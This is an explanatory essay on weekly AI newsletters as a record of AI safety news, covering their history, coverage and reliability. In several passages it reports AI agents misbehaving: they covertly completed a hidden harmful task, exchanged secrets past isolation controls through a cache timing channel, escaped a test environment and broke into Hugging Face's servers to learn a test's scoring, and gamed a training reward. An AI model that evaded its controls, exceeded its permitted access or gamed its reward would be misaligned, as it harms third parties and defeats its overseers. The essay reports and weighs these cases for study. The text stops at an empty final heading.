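# Weekly AI newsletters and commentary blogs as an informal record of AI safety developments

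## What these newsletters are and how they came to carry safety news

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making AI systems do what people intend. News in the field is scattered across research papers, company documents, laws, court filings and long arguments on social media. Since about 2022, a few authors have gathered much of it each week in newsletters and blog posts that also cover the rest of AI. The two who matter most here are Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zvi Mowshowitz. Clark writes Import AI, and Mowshowitz writes a weekly series on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, with titles that begin with "AI" and a number.

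A newsletter is a periodical that an author emails to subscribers and usually also posts on the web. *Newsletters*, a 2020 wiki entry by Multicore and Shah on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines them as "collected summaries of recent events, posts, and academic papers". That fits most issues, though Clark's *Import AI 477* (2026) is mainly a speech he had just given at an International Monetary Fund meeting. "Roundup" is the more exact word for a post that gathers many separate news items from one period, with comment, under one title.

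An item is one piece of news or one paper inside an issue, and is usually what a later reader wants to find. Its primary source is the paper, company document, law or statement it reports on. Clark's *Import AI 482* has four items and a short story. His issue from the week before shows how safety news appears in a general newsletter. In one item, he describes an experiment in which researchers at the company Scale AI gave AI agents an ordinary job in building a successor model, together with a hidden harmful task. The agents achieved the hidden task in 180 of 374 runs. Clark's few paragraphs are the item, and Scale AI's write-up is the primary source. Another item in that issue covers a startup that runs a biology laboratory for AI systems to use.

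### Import AI

Clark was a technology reporter at The Register and then Bloomberg before he became policy director of OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. The date of his first issue is uncertain. *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), a personal blog's review of fifty issues, puts the start in 2016 but gives no evidence.

The issue numbers make a 2016 start plausible. Issue 477 came out on 19 October 2026, and issue 482 was the newest on 24 November, which is a weekly rhythm. At that rate, 482 issues take a little over nine years, so unless Clark once published faster than weekly, the first issue came out no later than about September 2017. A 2016 start would allow for some dozens of skipped weeks. The exact date would have to come from the first issue itself.

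Clark's stated aim is broader than safety. On the newsletter's "about" page, he says the greatest challenge of the century is to make a "fast-moving technical world 'legible' to a large number of people". He argues that once more people have the information that a few now hold, societies will build what they need to stay stable, and he offers Import AI as his contribution. The newsletter covers safety research as part of that aim, as one of the subjects a wide public should be able to follow. Clark says on his personal site that 70,000 people read the newsletter each week.

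### The Alignment Newsletter

The best-documented newsletter from before 2022 had a much narrower purpose. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), had been sending his colleagues a weekly email on new work relevant to alignment, and he turned it into a public newsletter. The first issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah himself and one test recipient.

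A year later he had 889 subscribers, as he reported in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). The number puzzled him because he estimated that even if most people working on AI safety had signed up, they would account for only 100 or 200. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and two more were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no public sign of interest in the subject, and he could not easily find another five. He wrote for technical safety researchers and relied on their jargon, so he could not say what the other subscribers got out of the newsletter.

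He was clearer about the time it took, which was about 15 hours an issue, or 700 to 800 hours over the year. He thought he would not otherwise have spent 300 to 400 of those hours. The amount of writing he wanted to cover had grown "quite a lot", and he expected it to go on growing until he could not keep up. He considered paying other people to write summaries or summarising a smaller share of the work, and he leaned towards the second.

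Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter slipped to once a fortnight during the summer of 2019. By September, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), it had eight active summarisers with the option of pay, a formal application process for new ones, and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt. The new writers got it back to a weekly schedule. By April 2021, however, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again producing most of the text.

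By then his list had nearly tripled, to 2,443 subscribers, so although the share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over 50% to about 39%, the number who opened it had risen from about 450 to about 950.

The bigger change was in what he chose to cover. Although the alignment literature had grown, Shah was summarising fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, at greater length. He attributed this to his own views, which had settled since 2019. He now picked articles partly by how well they fitted his understanding of the problem, and he thought other researchers would pick quite a different set. He told readers that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field. A paper's absence from the back issues is weak evidence about whether it mattered. Shah may well have missed a 2018 paper or not understood it (he admitted to skipping good work in one theoretical area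 because he found it hard), while he may have read a 2021 paper and chosen not to include it.

The end came in stages. Shah, in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, has the dates of the audio versions, which may run slightly behind the emails:

| Issue | Audio version |
|---|---|
| 170 | 8 December 2021 |
| 171 | 23 January 2022 |
| 172 | 5 July 2022 |
| 173 | 21 July 2022 |

In issue 172, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", Shah explained that he had published nothing for more than five months because he had been very busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to start again but would not promise a weekly schedule, and he filled the issue with job advertisements and other notices whose deadlines had not yet passed. Issue 173 returned to research, with summaries of two large language models from DeepMind, where Shah now worked. The *Alignment Newsletter* entry on the EA Forum, the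 main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, listed over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, when no issue had appeared for months, so a lack of readers does not explain the hiatus.

Issue 173 seems to have been the last. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), the full list of issues on LessWrong, still ended there in November 2025. *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* (mypodcastdata) shows that the podcast feed ended at the same issue in June 2026. These checks don't cover the second half of 2026, but nothing points to a revival then. Shah explained the pause in July 2022, but his reasons for stopping a few weeks later have to be inferred. Tiredness and a full-time job seem the obvious ones.

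### The annual reviews by Larks

A different kind of record ended at about the same time. Every year Larks, a pseudonymous author on the EA Forum and LessWrong, published a long review comparing what each AI safety organisation had produced with its budget, to help donors decide where to give. The series began with *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which included a bibliography. The sixth and last review covered December 2020 to November 2021.

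Larks later said the work had become huge and somewhat painful, and complained of never knowing how many people it helped. The reviews received many upvotes on the forum, but so did posts that had taken far less effort. Another forum user offered to pay for reports on 2022 and 2023, which implies that Larks had not written them.

Other writers continued to publish overviews of the field. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* sorts research programmes into categories and gives rough figures for their funding and staff. It describes itself as different from "the late Larks reviews" because its main purpose is not to direct donations.

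### AI #1 and the series that followed

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users soon found that the chatbot, also called Sydney, could turn hostile. It told one person that its rules mattered more than not harming him, and it declared its love to a reporter from *The New York Times*. Screenshots spread widely. Mowshowitz had already written posts on individual AI topics, including one about tricking ChatGPT into breaking its rules on the day of its release, but this time he had too much material for a post on one subject. He opened *AI #1*, subtitled "Sydney and Bing", with a picture of his browser and explained that he was writing "because my open window of Bing-related tabs looked like this".

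He called the result an attempt at a roundup of Sydney and of the past week's AI events. Sydney took up most of it, and "In Other AI News This Week" is the fifteenth of twenty headings. He said at the start that he would leave out most things more than a week old, as well as constructive proposals for making AI safe, unless they bore on the week's events. He also excluded most technical material, partly because he was "not so up to speed on that kind of thing". He described himself as an amateur and warned that writing fast left little chance to get corrections from people who knew more.

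The emergency format became a routine. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, still has headings derived directly from the first post, including "They Took Our Jobs" and "In Other AI News". It came out just under 200 weeks after mid-February 2023, so he has hardly missed a week. He now covers the larger stories in separate posts and links to them from the weekly issue, but this has not solved the problem of the open tabs. He begins #197 by saying that he is back from a holiday and still behind, and he postpones one story to the following week. A week earlier, in *AI #196*, he gave thanks that readers trust him "to curate and bring this information to you".

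### Did general newsletters replace the dedicated ones?

The dates mostly don't support the idea, suggested by comparing these histories, that the specialised alignment publications stopped in 2022 and general newsletters took over their job.

Import AI was older than the Alignment Newsletter and ran alongside it throughout Shah's four years. In his 2019 retrospective, Shah argued that readers valued his opinions more than anything else in his newsletter, and he thought the same was true of Import AI and of ChinAI, a newsletter on AI in China. He described both as successful newsletters of the same kind as his and did not suggest that they were taking his readers.

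Mowshowitz's series started too late to have made Shah or Larks stop. Shah's long silence began in January 2022, about thirteen months before AI #1, and his last issue, number 173, came out seven months before it. Larks's final review covers a period that ended more than a year before AI #1. The surge of AI news after ChatGPT also came too late to have overwhelmed either of them, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, four months after issue 173. Shah did worry in 2019 about having too much to read, but he meant alignment papers and forum posts, and by 2021 he had dealt with the problem by choosing more strictly.

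Dedicated publications also continued to appear, which is evidence against the claim that general newsletters replaced them. In the months after Shah stopped, the ML Safety Newsletter, which summarises technical research, published its eighth issue, and the researcher Quintin Pope ran a series of alignment paper roundups on LessWrong. On 6 January 2023, about six weeks before AI #1, Esben Kran posted *AI improving AI*, the year's first weekly update from the research group Apart Research. The non-profit Center for AI Safety publishes an AI Safety Newsletter for readers with no technical background, and its *AISN #86* came out in November 2026. Transformer, a publication that reports on AI policy, covered the limits of government safety testing in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* in April 2026.

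The newsletters also differ in content, which may be the most telling difference. Shah summarised research papers for researchers, and often wanted the summary to be good enough that they could skip the paper. Mowshowitz began by excluding most technical work and most proposals for making AI safe. A reader who relied on the Alignment Newsletter for new methods of training or testing models would have found very few in AI #1.

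After ChatGPT there was more AI news than most people could follow, which probably made a weekly roundup more useful than before. The way AI #1 came about is some evidence for this. *Intellectual Progress in 2023* (2023), a blog essay written that December, also described the year's progress as "incredibly hard to keep up with in all the specifics". But these are two people's impressions. A monthly count of papers, model releases and policy announcements from 2021 to 2024 would be much better evidence, though even a steep rise would show only that the need had grown, not that it kept Mowshowitz writing. The available figures don't show whether Shah's readers moved to the general newsletters, because a list of 2,600 and a claimed readership of 70,000 could overlap almost entirely or hardly at all.

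If these histories share one cause, it is probably that each series depended on the hours of one person, even when others helped. Shah thought it bad for a project to come and go with its author's motivation, so he promised himself at the start to continue for at least six months, and later kept up a rolling three-month commitment. He still ran out of energy. Larks found the work painful, and Mowshowitz returns from a holiday to a backlog. Three authors are too few to establish a pattern, but what two of them said about their own work fits tiredness far better than competition.

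Neither series was running between Shah's last issue in July 2022 and AI #1 in February 2023, a gap that includes the release of ChatGPT. Import AI is the natural place to start for those seven months, along with Mowshowitz's individual posts and, at least for January 2023, the Apart Research updates. The fullest weekly account before the gap covers alignment research, as chosen and judged by one researcher, while the fullest one afterward covers events and has much less on the technical literature.

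## Choosing which newsletter to consult

The general newsletters all come out about once a week, but they cover very different things. Clark explains a handful of documents, Mowshowitz tries to comment on most of what happened, and the staff of Transformer follow politics and the AI companies. If a story is missing from one of them, the author may have thought it minor or run out of time, or may never cover stories of that kind. A reader has to know which of these applies before treating the omission as evidence.

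### Import AI

Clark's item in *Import AI 480* on a sensor-filled glove that Meta built to record how hands handle objects follows his usual pattern. He starts with a headline and a one-line teaser, then summarises the document, often in its authors' words. He gives his own view in a passage that begins "Why this matters" and ends with a link to the primary source. Issue 478 had five items and the next two had four each, and all three issues also included a short story.

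Of those 13 items, nine describe a company's own work, three come from other research papers, and one is from a US Defense Intelligence Agency report on space weapons. None reports a new law, a court case or an accident. Clark seems to want a document he can explain, including when he covers policy. In another issue, for example, he reproduced the full text of a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

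The date of an issue is a poor guide to the date of the work it covers. One of the 13 documents is a 2016 paper by NASA researchers on building industry on the Moon. Another presents ProgramBench, a test from May 2026 in which AI models have to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Clark covered it in the autumn because the best score had risen from 0% to 18.5%.

The amount of safety news varies a lot from week to week. In issue 478, three of the five items relate to safety. Resolution, a safety startup, had AI agents turn a hard geometry theorem into about 600,000 lines of computer-checkable proof, for an estimated $135,000, as groundwork for studying how models learn. A single researcher at Mirendil, another startup, trained a language model in three and a half months with AI help. Clark sees this as a sign that AI is speeding up AI research.

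The third item shows that Clark gives enough detail for a reader to understand an attack from his summary alone. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack the controls around its training environment. Agents in separate virtual machines had to exchange secrets without a network connection or a shared file, which the controls should have made impossible. One agent pushed chosen data out of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Another timed how long the data took to reload and recovered the message from the pattern of fast and slow loads.

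Neither of the next two issues has an item mainly about safety, though the subject comes up in Clark's comments. In the item on Meta's glove, he imagines a rogue AI system paying people to wear it so that it could guide their work and collect data from them. He says he has begun to find it useful to ask how an AI would use the papers he reads. Import AI is good for learning what a piece of research did and why an informed person thought it mattered, but Clark doesn't try to list all of a month's safety papers.

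### Mowshowitz's weekly posts

*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has 30 headings. It starts with everyday uses of language models, then covers new features, deepfakes, education, jobs, company finances and regulation before alignment, which is heading 27. Many of the headings recur almost every week. *AI #151*, from January 2026, has 24 headings, and Mowshowitz was still using 16 of them in November.

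He also adds headings for current news. In August 2026, his *AI #181* had one for Congress's questions about recent hacks and another for people who still thought the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had been a marketing gimmick.

An item under one of these headings can be a single sentence or several paragraphs of argument. In *AI #151*, he gives one sentence to a new OpenAI coding model. In the same issue, he gives four reasons why he thinks a paper by Ali Merali is wrong to project that better AI models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. He constantly quotes social media posts, so his issues also record much of the field's reaction at the time.

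Safety news can appear well before the alignment heading, so someone who reads only the last few sections will miss some of it. In the same January issue, Mowshowitz mentions that three members of xAI's safety team had left in a passage about sexualised images, under the heading "Fun With Media Generation". The US military's plan to put xAI's model Grok on its classified networks has its own heading, "Autonomous Killer Robots", halfway down the list.

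The drawback of this breadth is length. One reader, who follows AI to write a newsletter, counted 11 posts by Mowshowitz in the first half of April 2026, totaling about 97,000 words, which would take about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. The same reader would choose Mowshowitz if allowed to follow only one person, but advises others to skim.

The count covers everything he published in those two weeks, including posts outside the numbered series. Those extra posts have become essential, because he sometimes moves a whole subject into them. In *AI #151* he explains that news about Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products, had filled a large part of his recent issues. He would leave it out of the weekly posts and cover it in separate updates, "at least for now".

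He also moves single stories into separate posts. In *AI #193*, he did this with a reply to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and an account of changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The weekly issue may contain only one sentence about such a story and a link, so readers often need the separate post for the week's biggest story.

### What Mowshowitz postpones or leaves out

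Even at this length he can't cover everything, and he often tells his readers what he has put off. His introductions from the autumn of 2026 make it easy to follow how he decides, under time pressure, what to cover now, later or not at all.

In early October he postponed discussing Anthropic's attempts to consult religious leaders until the following week, citing triage, and did not know whether the subject would warrant its own post. He was then still waiting for Google's model Gemini 4 Argon. Two weeks later he apologised for not having finished his account of the model's safety documentation, because "life has gotten in the way". In the same introduction he decided against a separate post on Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, because he thought Meta had oversold it.

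In AI #197, in early December, Mowshowitz reported that he had "finally" covered OpenAI's announcement that it would let some outside evaluators work inside the company. That week he put off covering a Center for AI Safety paper that proposed designing AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to think they deserved rights, though he had already called the approach a terrible mistake. A reader who stopped at that issue would know his verdict on the paper but hardly any of his reasons.

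These notes help someone working from the back issues distinguish what he lacked time to cover from what he thought unimportant. They also mean that a search for a story should extend at least two or three weeks past the event and include the separate posts.

A newsletter can also leave out subjects without saying so. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that he leaves some subjects to other people because he has no time to look into them, and avoids others because his opinions on them might make it harder to discuss the rest productively. He didn't say which subjects, so if he never mentions something, it could be because he had no time for it, chose to avoid it, or saw it and didn't care.

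### Whether bundling brings safety news more readers

In the same November 2025 post, he estimated that his most popular posts never get twice the views of a typical one, and that his least popular get at most 30% fewer. The least popular are those only about AI alignment or policy.

If a typical post gets 10,000 views, a post on alignment alone would get at least 7,000. If Mowshowitz put the same material into a weekly issue with typical traffic, up to 3,000 more people would open the page, an increase of up to 43%. Bundling safety with other news probably puts it in front of some people who wouldn't have chosen to read about it.

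It is unclear how many readers reach the alignment section. In *AI #193* it comes after 26 other headings, though readers can click through to it from the contents list. Mowshowitz's posts on alignment alone may also be longer or more technical than his others, so the subject may not be the only thing that keeps readers away. He published no view counts with his estimate, so nobody else can separate these effects. He also thinks his ideas spread mostly when other people quote or repackage them, which page views don't measure.

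A loss of at most 30% is fairly small, and he has evidently accepted it. He writes about games less often than he would like, however, because he says those posts drive readers away for good. Moving large stories out of the weekly issue works against bundling, since an important development in alignment or policy may end up in a post that fewer people open. When he linked to his post on the Model Spec, he warned that it was "for diehards only".

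### Transformer Weekly and the AI Safety Newsletter

Transformer publishes its weekly briefing on Fridays. The briefing opens with three short news items and a signed essay on "The Big Story". Next come quotations from the week's arguments, then lists of brief notes on policy, political influence, industry, job changes, and research.

Transformer mostly covers policy and industry. An April 2026 issue had about 25 lines on policy and nine on research, which covered five pieces of work. The industry notes, arranged by company, were the longest part. The research notes are short but can be careful. One reports that, in a comparison of how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs, Grok and Gemini were more likely to encourage the delusions than ChatGPT and Claude were. It also mentions that the researchers had not tested the newest models.

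Shakeel Hashim's essay in that issue is an example of how the writers treat a safety story. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had taken six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly check the final version. Hashim concluded that no AI company should decide whether its own model is safe to release. He did not explain how the jailbreak worked, so someone studying jailbreaks would have to go to the institute, though the omission hardly matters to someone studying the politics of testing.

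Transformer Weekly also skips some weeks. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, from March 2026, included a notice that there would be no briefing the next Friday. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* included a similar notice for 21 August, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, announced a break on 13 November for a staff retreat. A story from one of those weeks may appear late or only in a separate article.

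The AI Safety Newsletter from the Center for AI Safety is the narrowest of the four because it covers only safety. The reader who counted Mowshowitz's words calls it perhaps the best place to find the latest safety news. It suits someone who wants the main events without thirty headings. The Center also takes part in the debates the newsletter covers, as the paper on AI rights shows.

The newsletters are not entirely independent. The April issue of Transformer linked to Mowshowitz's roundup of concerns that Claude Opus 4.7 gave suspiciously rehearsed answers to questions about its welfare. When a story appears in both, one writer may have found it through the other.

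### One week in three newsletters

The week ending Thursday 5 November 2026 shows roughly how much the three general newsletters overlap. Mowshowitz published AI #193 that day, and Transformer's briefing followed on Friday. It is less certain which of Clark's issues belongs to that week. Issue 477 came out on Monday 19 October, so if he published every Monday, issue 478 came out on 26 October and issue 479 on 2 November. The table includes both 478 and 479 in case he did not.

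An item counts here if it concerns serious harm from AI systems or a way to prevent it. That includes AI speeding up its own development, which Mowshowitz and Transformer both treat as a danger. The count covers every item in Import AI, Mowshowitz's introduction and contents list, and the opening summary and main stories in Transformer. It excludes Transformer's shorter notes and includes each of Mowshowitz's headings as one item, so the totals for those two are minimums.

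| Kind of item | Mowshowitz, AI #193 | Irwin and colleagues, Transformer | Clark, Import AI 478 and 479 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | None | None |
| Evaluations | The AI model GLM 5.3 compromises the Firefox browser | A report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's work | OpenAI's agents get around its controls (478) |
| Company policy | Anthropic's warning about faster AI progress; OpenAI's revised Model Spec | None | None |
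| Law | The new Congress and its worries about AI | What Democrats may do about AI after the midterm elections | None |
| Research | OpenAI's Astra edits the internal weights of language models; monitoring at OpenAI | None | Mathematics for alignment; a model trained by one researcher with AI help (478) |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 3 in issue 478, none in issue 479 |

If issue 479 is Clark's entry for the week, the three newsletters have nine items covering eight stories, and only the consequences of the midterm elections appear twice. If issue 478 is used instead, they have twelve items covering eleven stories. The second story count may be too high, because Mowshowitz's heading on monitoring at OpenAI may overlap with Clark's item on OpenAI's controls, and a two-word note is too short to tell.

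Mowshowitz has the most items on either count, but his total depends on what is included. He doesn't say in his one-line note on Binance whether the attackers used AI, and without that item he has six, none of them incidents. The table leaves out four of his headings: deepfakes, AI agents and a secure Defense Department network, export controls on chips, and rivals training their models on Astra's outputs. Including them would bring his total to 11.

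The newsletters differed most revealingly in how they covered Anthropic's revised S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz opened his issue with a sentence from the filing in which Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Transformer had covered the filing the week before as a business story. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) began its summary with Anthropic's loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year on revenue of $16.3 billion.

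On the same Thursday that AI #193 came out, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its own report on the acceleration at Anthropic. Its researchers had spent several months studying internal figures and interviewing employees. They estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement.

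Irwin and colleagues put the report first in Friday's summary and described some of the strongest alarm they had seen among safety researchers in some time. Mowshowitz doesn't name the report in his introduction or contents list, most likely because he published on the day it came out. Someone who read only his introduction would have learned of the company's warning but not the outside estimate. For events on a Thursday or Friday, it is safer to check his next issue as well.

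One week can't show how much each newsletter usually covers. This week included a national election, which drew Transformer's main essay towards party politics, and Mowshowitz found it relatively quiet. Clark's total fell from three to zero from one issue to the next, so choosing a different week could easily change his place in the comparison. Transformer's cell for incidents is empty, but its writers don't necessarily ignore them. In the same issue, they expected Congress to investigate how AI companies had responded to recent hacks. A fair estimate would need several months of full issues, sorted by two people working separately to see how often they disagree about what counts as safety.

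### Matching the question to the newsletter

The newsletters overlap so little that it makes sense to choose one based on the research question. The second choice in the table is for checking what the first one left out.

| Question | Start with | Then try |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in AI safety in a particular week? | Mowshowitz's numbered issue and the posts he links to | His next two or three issues, for postponed stories |
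| What were the main safety events, briefly and without other AI news? | AI Safety Newsletter | Mowshowitz's introductions |
| What did a particular paper do, and why might it matter? | Import AI, if Clark chose it | The paper itself |
| What happened to a bill, or how did AI figure in an election? | Transformer Weekly | Mowshowitz, under "The Quest for Sane Regulations" |
| Who joined or left an AI company? | Transformer Weekly, under "Moves" | Mowshowitz's weekly issue |
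| How did people in the field react to an event? | Mowshowitz | Transformer Weekly, under "The Discourse" |
| What did a company publish about the safety of a new model? | Mowshowitz's separate post on the model | Transformer's main essay for that week |
| Which technical alignment papers came out before mid-2022? | Shah's Alignment Newsletter | The annual reviews by Larks |
| Which technical safety papers came out later? | ML Safety Newsletter | Import AI, for a small selection |

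## Checking an early report against what was later established

An issue published within days of an event has a reliable date, but its author could use only what the people involved had disclosed by then, so some of it will turn out to be incomplete or wrong. Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander both tell their readers to expect errors, and their descriptions of their methods help to predict which ones.

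### How Mowshowitz corrects his posts

Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog's "about" page that he is a journalist who strives for accuracy but "cannot do full fact checking on everything". He attributes this to the need for speed, the cost of thorough checking and his decision to keep the blog free. He expects to make errors of fact and logic, and isn't sure whether he makes too many or too few. More time spent checking one item leaves a weekly writer less time for the others.

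Mowshowitz also warns that corrections after posting are common, and advises anyone who wants the most accurate version to click through from the email to the website. The email stays as it was sent, so it may differ from the website version with the same title and date. The website version may include a fact he learned days later. He doesn't promise to mark such changes, and a reader without an earlier copy of the page may have no way to see them.

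Mowshowitz asks readers to report errors in the comments, and if a mistake matters to the person who reports it, he is willing to correct it in a later post for people who read only the emails. He publishes on both WordPress and Substack but calls Substack the primary site, so the Substack page is the one to check, since a crosspost may still have the old text.

This system depends on complaints. Mowshowitz invites anyone unhappy with how he has quoted or described them to contact him, and promises to do his best to fix the online version. He will probably hear quickly about a mistake involving a well-known researcher with friends among his readers, but a wrong number from an obscure paper may stay up for years because nobody who knows the right one sees the post. The lack of a correction is therefore weak evidence that an item is accurate.

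His own stated doubts are a better guide. He says he tries to indicate how much he trusts each note's source, and that he either flags very doubtful claims or holds them back. Copying his caveats along with the items helps keep a labelled rumour from being recorded as fact.

### Quotations that differ from the original

When Mowshowitz quotes a passage, he fixes capitalisation and obvious typos, adds or removes paragraph breaks, and sometimes turns the text into a numbered list. He says he marks cuts with an ellipsis and puts paraphrases that supply missing context in square brackets. But he also says that he edits quotations for length and readability, and that these changes "will typically be unmarked", so a quotation without an ellipsis may still be incomplete.

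Mowshowitz says he aims to keep all the relevant context, and most of these edits are harmless to someone who wants the gist. They matter when the exact wording is important, as in a company's safety commitment or a disputed remark, and he advises readers to check the original "when in doubt and where it matters". Searching the original for a whole quoted sentence may find nothing, so it helps to try a few distinctive words from the middle of the sentence before concluding that the original has changed.

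An accurate quotation can also mislead because Mowshowitz often quotes claims to reject them. In an issue from early October 2026, he quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that about 65% of people in the US use generative AI several times a week. Mowshowitz then wrote that he thought Chollet's numbers were wrong. He preferred figures from Olivia Moore of the investment firm a16z, who had reported that nearly half of US consumers use AI and that 25% use it daily.

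Chollet's 65% and the 25% measure different things, but the 65% is still hard to reconcile with Moore's total of under half. Mowshowitz had asked Anthropic's model Opus to find Chollet's source. Opus didn't find it, and its guess was a Pew figure that counts any interaction with AI. Anyone who copied the 65% from the issue as a usage statistic would be citing Mowshowitz for a number he didn't believe.

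### Alexander's estimate of his own errors

Alexander regularly posts long collections of links on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He opens *Links For February 2026* (2026) by saying he hasn't independently verified each link. On average, he writes, commenters find evidence that two or three links in each post are "wrong or misleading". He corrects these as he sees them and highlights important corrections later, but he can't guarantee he will have caught them all by the time someone reads the post.

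The notice doesn't support an error rate, because he gives no total for the links. The February post has at least 50 numbered entries, but many contain several links, so dividing by the number of entries would give the wrong rate. The same notice appears word for word in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 1)* (2026), so it is a standing estimate rather than a count for either post. It also covers only the errors that commenters notice, so the true number is probably higher.

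The estimate also doesn't carry over to Mowshowitz, who covers other subjects for other readers. It is most useful as a warning about single entries. In the February post, for example, Alexander reports that ChatGPT had apparently been rewarded in training for using its calculator, and so secretly added 1 and 1 on 5% of users' queries. He classifies this as a new kind of alignment failure. The claim may well be right, but the post is only evidence that Alexander found it interesting, and he may not have checked it.

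### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. The attack is a good test of early reporting because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts of it, weeks apart.

The first account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July. The company blamed the breach on an autonomous system of AI agents and said it did not know which model powered it. The following Tuesday, 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI gave a fuller timeline on 5 August, in a talk at the security conference Black Hat.

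*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published its own report the same day as theirs.

| Question | On 16 July | In late July | By 26 August |
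|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | A system of AI agents, model unknown | Models that OpenAI was testing | The same |
| When did it happen? | "Over a weekend" | No exact dates from either company | 11 to 13 July, after preparations elsewhere |
| How many took part? | No count of agents | One model, or two | About 700 agents, out of some 1,200 in contact with each other |
| Why? | No motive given | To steal the answers to a test | Mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked |

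For five days, the public did not know whose model it was. Mowshowitz usually publishes on Thursdays. If he skipped no weeks before AI #193 on 5 November, #177 came out on 16 July, the day of the disclosure, and #178 came out two days after OpenAI's statement. Calling the model unknown in #177 would have been correct at the time.

A newsletter writer who repeated Hugging Face's account accurately could still have been wrong, because a primary source published during an investigation can contain guesses. The company wrote that it didn't know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", meaning a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a model that anyone can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that an AI developer had lost control of its own test.

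### When the attack happened

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the incident, but added that, according to Hugging Face, it had occurred "earlier this week". Hugging Face had used those words in its first disclosure, a post published on Thursday 16 July, but for when it "detected and responded to" the intrusion. Hugging Face also said in the post that the attacker had moved through its systems over a weekend, so a careful reader could have dated the intrusion to about 11 and 12 July.

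The later accounts seem at first to disagree about how long the attack lasted. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the intruder spent about two and a half days inside its systems. In the same passage, the recovered actions run from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days.

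The technology newsletter Platformer cites a Reuters report that the escape from OpenAI's test environment began on 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face followed on 11 July. Counting back two and a half days from the afternoon of 13 July also gives the early hours of 11 July, so both durations are right.

Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, meaning the period they investigated. Someone who copied 26 June as the start of the attack would introduce a third start date that is 15 days off.

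### How many agents took part

The early reports counted different things. Hugging Face counted actions. It had recorded more than 17,000 by 16 July and put the figure at about 17,600 in its later reconstruction. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on 28 July that two of the company's models had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, while the programmer and blogger Simon Willison referred to "the model".

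An agent is a running copy of a model that has been given a task and tools, so two models can run as hundreds of agents at once. Toner's figure is therefore compatible with the later one. Mowshowitz made the same distinction when the New York politician Alex Bores summarised the findings of the August report. He accepted the summary except that he changed "model" to "model instances".

The security blog Breached.Company wrongly reported in July that a single agent had carried out the attack. After the final reports came out, it wrote that "it was not one agent, and it was not a weekend", and counted itself among the outlets that had made the mistake. The second half of that correction is a little unfair to the July reports, because the intruders were inside Hugging Face from Saturday to Monday. "A weekend" was nearly right for that part of the attack and wrong only for the whole operation.

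A count from OpenAI's records later replaced these. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them later joined the attack. Hugging Face probably could not have produced either number, because it saw the actions on its own servers but not the agents behind them. Even its later reconstruction referred to "an autonomous AI agent".

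Mistakes continued after the better figures were public. One day after the investigators published, the programming school Codely sent out *The swarm of 1,200 agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The title's count includes about 500 agents that had used the message board but not joined the attack. The investigators' long report gave the counts with and without these agents next to each other, and Codely used the larger one, which made a better headline. Ingram, who writes the newsletter Torment Nexus, reproduced a diagram from the investigation but still gave a figure of up to several thousand agents. He may have been counting a larger group, so his number needs checking against its source before anyone calls it an error.

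### Why the agents attacked

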